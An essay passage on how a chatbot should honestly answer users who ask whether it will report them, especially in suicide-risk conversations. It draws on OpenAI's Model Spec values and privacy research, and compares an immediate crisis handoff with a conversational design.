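Many users will find it easiest to ask the chatbot itself what happens to their words. OpenAI's general guidance for how it should answer is in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026), which organises the company's public description of how its models should behave around five values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises honesty and transparency as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. Supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, and care includes considering the circumstances of the people affected.

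All three values bear on how a model should answer "Will you report me?" The user needs a truthful answer to choose what to say next, and someone in distress needs it in plain language. But the values can conflict, because a truthful answer may lead a suicidal person to stop talking. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the new examples have answers too obvious to teach a model how to handle difficult cases. This question is a difficult case, and a worked example would be valuable.

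A good answer would be short and fit the user's situation. If an adult has mentioned suicidal thoughts and hasn't named a contact, the chatbot could say that software checks chats for signs of danger, that staff may read flagged chats, and that the company doesn't call the police over self-harm but may do so over a serious threat to someone else. A teenager on a linked account would also need to hear that a parent may get an alert. The chatbot could then ask what the person is afraid would happen, which shows that the conversation can continue.

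The chatbot can give this answer only if it has the facts. Its training may have ended before the company last changed its policy, so the company should supply the current rules during the conversation. If the chatbot can't see whether the user has named a contact or whether a reviewer will read the chat, it should tell the user that. "I can't report you" might be true of the chatbot, but on its own it would mislead a user whose chat can reach staff who make reports.

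Falsely promising confidentiality would be worse. It might get a frightened person to talk in the moment, but they would be taking a risk they hadn't agreed to. If an alert followed, they could lose trust in the next person or service that offered help. Some participants in the focus groups by Ghosh and colleagues had been "outed" as suicidal against their will, and such experiences made them reluctant to reach out again.

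A false promise also makes true ones less useful. In the first example, ruling out police visits was enough to get the person talking, but only if they believed it. If b is how likely they think it is that the company will keep its word, their total expected loss is

0.9 + 4 + 8 × (1 − b)

With a benefit of 10, they disclose only if b is above about 36%. A user who has caught the chatbot in a lie about privacy could easily have a lower b, and then even a sincere policy of never sending the police wouldn't help them.

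The hardest case for honesty is a man who asks the question because he is planning to kill someone. A false "no" might keep him talking long enough for the police to find him. But the company can't reliably tell him from the father with unwanted thoughts, and it would give many other people the same false answer. Once a court case revealed this, nobody would have reason to trust the chatbot's answer again. The chatbot can refuse to help him and tell him that serious threats may lead to a report, without giving the exact threshold.

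A warning in every sensitive conversation would mostly reach people talking about things like grief, illness or divorce, though it might seem more honest than waiting for users to ask. If 50,000 of a million weekly users raise something sensitive and, in line with OpenAI's estimate, 1,500 of them write explicitly about suicide, then about 97% of the people warned will have written nothing explicit about it. They would mostly learn from the warning that confiding in a chatbot is dangerous. People at risk could also learn which words to leave out, and everyone else might learn to ignore it.

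Ghosh and colleagues recommend giving simple privacy information at several points before and during use. A company could explain its rules when someone opens an account, keep them one tap away in every chat, and bring them up when a user asks or when it may soon alert someone. A late warning comes after the user has already disclosed. Therapists avoid this by explaining the limits of confidentiality at the start, but people often start using a chatbot for recipes and have forgotten the explanation by the time they mention suicide. A short reminder when the conversation first turns to suicide would be fairer than a late warning, but it might stop some people from continuing. Companies could test the wording and timing in the kind of randomised trial described earlier.

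### One conversation under two designs

Suppose a 30-year-old man has used a chatbot for months to apply for jobs and has named his sister as his contact. Late one night he writes that he keeps thinking about ending his life, then asks whether the chatbot will report him.

Under one design, the chatbot immediately stops the conversation and shows him a fixed message with a crisis-line number and a button that connects him to a counsellor. Reviewers see the flag, and within an hour his sister gets a text asking her to check on him.

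This design is fast, puts a trained person within reach, and doesn't depend on the judgement of a model whose safety training may weaken in long conversations. If he is in more danger than he has admitted, his sister's call could save his life. But he never gets an answer to his question, and nobody has asked whether he plans to act. He may reply that he was joking. If his sister's call shocks him, he may leave suicide out next time, or discuss it on a service he believes isn't monitored.

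Under the other design, the chatbot acknowledges how hard his message must have been to write. It answers his question by telling him that staff may read the chat and that his sister may hear from the company if they think he is in serious danger, but that the company doesn't call the police over self-harm. It then asks whether he is thinking of acting on these thoughts tonight. He replies that he isn't, but that the thoughts are coming more often and he doesn't want his sister to panic.

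The chatbot offers him the crisis line and suggests that he contact his sister himself. He and the chatbot write a message telling her that he is having a bad night and would like her to call, and he sends it. A reviewer still reads the chat, but may decide that a separate alert would add nothing. The explanation can also help him. Knapp (2024) argues in *The Psychotherapeutic Benefits of Informed Consent with Suicidal Patients* that there is no clear break between informed consent and therapy, because the consent process can itself be therapeutic. Ghosh and colleagues similarly found that young adults who had written a safety plan with a supportive therapist were more willing to use it.

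This version depends on his telling the truth. He has just learned that the company may text his sister if he is in serious danger, so he has a reason to deny that he plans to act tonight. The model may also misjudge his answers, or keep him talking when he needs a person. If he refuses every offer, the company still has to decide whether to alert his sister against his wishes.

Nobody has shown which design leads to fewer suicide attempts. The immediate handoff might help more people on the first night, while the slower conversation might make more of them willing to disclose again when the danger returns. A trial would have to follow people beyond the first conversation to measure whether they disclose again. It should also record whether they contacted anyone and whether they later attempted suicide.

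If the man had written that he had already begun an attempt, the two designs should respond in almost the same way. The chatbot should urge him to call the emergency services at once, and the company should alert his sister without waiting for his permission. Under the second design, he would still be told about the alert.
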